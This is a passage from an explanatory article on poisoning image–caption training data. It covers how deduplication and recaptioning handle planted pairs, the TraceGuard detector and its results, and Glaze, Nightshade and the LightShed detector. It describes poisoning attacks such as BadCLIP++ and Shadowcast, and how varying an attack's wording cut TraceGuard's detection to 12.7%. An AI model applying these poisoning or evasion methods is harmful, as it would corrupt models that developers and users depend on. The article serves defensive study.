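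| Checks of size, source and watermarks | 7.6 million | The address of a stock-photo company, or a visible watermark | An unmarked picture on any other site |
| New captions | None | Nothing, but it replaces misleading alt text | False details or words in the picture |

None of these steps compares a picture with its original caption. LAION's makers had already scored the pictures with CLIP, but only when they first collected them, so that check does not cover files that changed later.

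Removing duplicates offers some protection, because an attacker who plants the same picture a thousand times may end up with only one copy in the dataset. The pipeline first uses a perceptual hash. Then a model trained to detect copies turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers, and the pipeline treats two pictures as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their lists is at least 0.75. This second step also catches cropped, mirrored and recoloured versions.

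From each group of duplicates, the pipeline keeps the copy with the best resolution and visual appeal. A defender can't identify the genuine copy from either quality, so an edited version of the nursery's photograph could replace the original. The copy detector also largely ignores written words. It gave two bar charts with the same layout a similarity of 0.92, although their titles and data were completely different.

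Four vision-language models write new captions for each picture, one briefly and three at length. This captioning took about 79% of the project's 175,000 GPU hours.

Words inside the picture can end up in the new caption. In an example from Aubin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite captioned a textbook diagram of a plant. It copied the diagram's heading about roots, stems and leaves word for word and listed most of the labels. If someone had written a false claim in the diagram, the caption could have repeated that too, and the picture and caption would have agreed.

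MONET may not be typical, but its steps are designed to find attractive, safe and varied pictures. A model trained on MONET did better than one trained on the same number of pairs chosen at random from the original pool.

### When a planted pair matches

A quality filter can catch a careless attack. If an attacker gives a few hundred images the wrong captions, those pairs will tend to have low CLIP scores. More careful attacks keep each image and caption plausible, so no pair looks wrong on its own.

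*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a few planted pairs in a large dataset must all push the model in the same direction, or their effect will be lost among the other pairs. The planted pairs may therefore share a phrase, or link one kind of picture with another kind of text, and a defender can search the whole dataset for those patterns.

Suppose somebody plants hundreds of different pictures of garden tools, each with a caption that names the same brand of saw. A person looking at one picture and its caption might see nothing odd. But the pictures most similar to a planted picture of a rake would have captions about rakes, and deleting the brand name would make the planted caption more like those.

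TraceGuard uses a ready-made CLIP model to find each example's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and among the texts. It then measures six features:

- whether examples with similar pictures also have similar texts
- whether examples with similar texts also have similar pictures
- whether going from picture neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same examples as going in the opposite order
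- how much similarity drops when the comparison switches from pictures to texts, or the reverse
- how common the example's most frequent phrase is in the dataset
- how much better the text fits its neighbours after the removal of one phrase

The first of these is

S(i) = (1/k) × Σ e(yᵢ) · e(yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the k = 10 examples j whose pictures are most similar to picture i, yᵢ and yⱼ are the texts, and e turns a text into a list of numbers with length 1. A low value means that similar pictures have quite different texts.

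No single feature works for every attack, and an unusual but honest pair can have an extreme value too. TraceGuard therefore looks for agreement:

1. It combines the six features into five rankings of the dataset, from most to least suspicious.
2. It counts how many of the five rankings place each example in their top 10%.
3. It chooses as its base the ranking whose top examples most often rank high in the others as well.
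4. It decides how much of that ranking to treat as suspicious.
5. It looks for a better set, using uncommon phrases that the suspicious examples share or a sharp drop in the feature values.
6. It removes whichever set stands out most clearly from the rest of the dataset.

For the fourth step, it chooses the share p of the dataset that gives the highest value of

p × (c − 2)

where c is the average count from step 2 among the top examples minus the average among all the others. In an invented dataset, the top 5% might have an average count of 4.2 and the rest 0.3. Then c is 3.9 and the value is 0.05 × 1.9, or 0.095. If the next 5% were mostly clean, c for the top 10% might fall to 2.3, which gives 0.10 × 0.3, or 0.03. TraceGuard would choose the top 5%. The developer doesn't have to know in advance how many examples are poisoned.

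### How well does TraceGuard work?

Li and colleagues tested it on 19 attack set-ups. Eight targeted CLIP-style image–text training and nine targeted the fine-tuning of vision-language models. The researchers used the other two to test whether the method also worked on attacks that altered only pictures. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Poisoned examples removed by CLIP score | Removed by TraceGuard | Clean examples lost with TraceGuard |
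|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 91.3% | 4.1% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 100% | 4.7% |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% | 99.5% | 16.2% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 100% | 7.4% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 100% | 4.5% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% | 98.4% | 5.4% |

Filtering by CLIP score ranges from perfect to useless, depending on whether the attack leaves a mismatch between image and text. VDC, which uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies, had the best average among the existing filters. It removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples, but it also removed 23.0% of the clean ones.

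Removing most of the poisoned examples doesn't always stop an attack. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 set-ups. Against the ToxicTextCLIP attack, however, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned examples, but the success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate check on the same attack, removing every poisoned example cut the rate to 1.55%, so the remaining 8.7% were enough to keep the attack working.

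TraceGuard also performs poorly when few examples are poisoned, missing the BadCLIP++ examples at all four poisoning rates tested between zero and 5%. Planted pictures on the web would probably make up a far smaller share, since the $60 attack on expired domains described earlier controls about 0.01% of a dataset. If TraceGuard kept its average detection and false-positive rates at that level, only about one in 550 of the examples it removed would be poisoned.

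That precision would be far too low for a detector that interrupts users, but a developer with plenty of data may accept it. In a dataset the size of MONET, removing 5.4% of the clean pairs would discard about 5.6 million. The loss may be larger when data comes from several sources. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of unpoisoned single-source datasets and 20% of a mixed one. It could also remove more from some sources than others, which would change what the model learns about.

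An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes evade it. When the wording of one text-based attack was varied, TraceGuard's removal rate fell from 100% to 12.7%, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from about 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both the pictures and the text in another attack cut detection to 1%, but the attack then rarely worked even without a filter. The second result fits TraceGuard's premise that hiding the pattern ruins the attack, though the first shows that this doesn't always happen.

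The timing measurements covered datasets of up to about 600,000 examples, and MONET is more than 170 times larger. The method is promising for a fine-tuning dataset from outside sources, but its value for a web-scale collection is untested.

### How do Glaze and Nightshade work?

Some people plant altered pictures to protect their own work. A University of Chicago lab developed Glaze and Nightshade, the best-known tools for this, after an artist asked in 2022 whether one of the lab's earlier programs could protect her art. It couldn't, but she told the researchers about a meeting of artists worried about AI. The lab's Ben Zhao offered to help at that meeting, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*.

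Both tools make *protective image perturbations*, small pixel changes meant to disrupt training. They use the same kind of calculation as the small changes that mislead a finished model, but they have to work on models that nobody has trained yet. In outline, the problem is

minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(z)) subject to visible change(δ) ≤ ε

where x is the artist's picture, δ is the change, z is a different picture, F turns a picture into the features a model might learn from, and ε limits how much a viewer should notice. The altered picture still looks like x to a person, while its features move towards those of z.

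The tools differ in their choice of z. Glaze uses a version of the same picture in another artist's style, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025). The style is different enough to confuse the model but close enough to keep the changes small. A model trained on the result should then fail to imitate the original artist properly.

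Nightshade uses a picture of something else as z. If the nursery applied Nightshade to the photograph of the apple tree, z might be a picture of a bicycle. Visitors would still see a tree, but a model trained on enough such photographs could start to draw something like a bicycle when a user asked for an apple tree. Tens of pictures can have a significant effect, because training datasets often contain few examples of any one thing. An attack on one concept may also damage related ones, such as "puppy" and "wolf" when the target is "dog".

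This makes Nightshade a form of data poisoning, whatever the artist's reasons. Rewriting captions may not stop it, because a captioning model would probably call the tree a tree, which is the label the attack relies on.

### Can people or detectors recognise protected pictures?

The changes are meant to be hard to see, but how visible they are depends on the tool, its settings and the picture. Users of Glaze choose how much change to accept. Mist, another protection tool, leaves more noticeable marks, especially at high strength. As with other small pixel changes, dense texture hides the pattern better than flat colour. Someone who sees only the protected version has no original to compare it with, and might mistake a faint pattern for compression artefacts or part of the style.

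Software can find the pattern much more reliably. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly downloadable protection tools to make as many protected pictures as they needed, then trained a detector on them.

For each picture, LightShed tries to reconstruct only the added pattern and ignore the rest. Martin and colleagues explain that it then calculates the pattern's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its values are:

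H = −Σ p(v) × log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of the pattern that has the value v. If the reconstruction is blank, every value is the same and H is 0. If four values are equally common, H is 2. LightShed flags the picture when H exceeds a threshold, and can then subtract the pattern to get a cleaned picture.

LightShed, by Foerster and colleagues, recognised 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the unprotected ones. They report that it also works against Glaze, but their summary gives no detection rate. The Nightshade figures come from a test set and may not hold on the web.

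Martin and colleagues found that using both tools on the same picture made the pattern easier to detect. They also found that the changes follow the picture's structure instead of spreading evenly like random noise, which may help explain why people overlook changes that a trained detector catches.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove the protection, so a developer may not need a special program.

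### What do artists and developers say?

Nightshade is meant to make it risky for AI developers to ignore artists' wishes. A site can ask crawlers to stay away but can't force them to. If some of the site's pictures could damage a model, developers would have a reason to respect the request. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, says that Glaze and Mist aren't sufficient for this purpose. It also argues that detection wouldn't defeat this purpose, because a developer who filtered out every protected picture would be doing what the artists wanted.

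That argument works only if the developer throws the pictures away. LightShed and similar methods can clean them, making them usable for training again. But cleaning takes computing time, and a developer would have to check millions or billions of pictures to find the protected ones, so the protection tools may deter some developers without stopping a determined one.

Developers have publicly argued more about the right to train than about tools such as Glaze and Nightshade. Stability AI called Getty Images' lawsuit over its training data an "overt threat" to the generative AI industry, the University of Cambridge reported in June 2025, but that remark was about copyright, not these tools. OpenAI responded to complaints about imitation by blocking some requests for pictures in the style of living artists, which limits what users can generate but doesn't keep anyone's work out of training.

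By then, people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. LightShed's stated aim is to warn those artists and encourage stronger tools. Its detector is better suited to finding images altered by artists than by criminals, because it learns from software that anyone can download. An attacker using a private method would leave no public examples for it to learn from.
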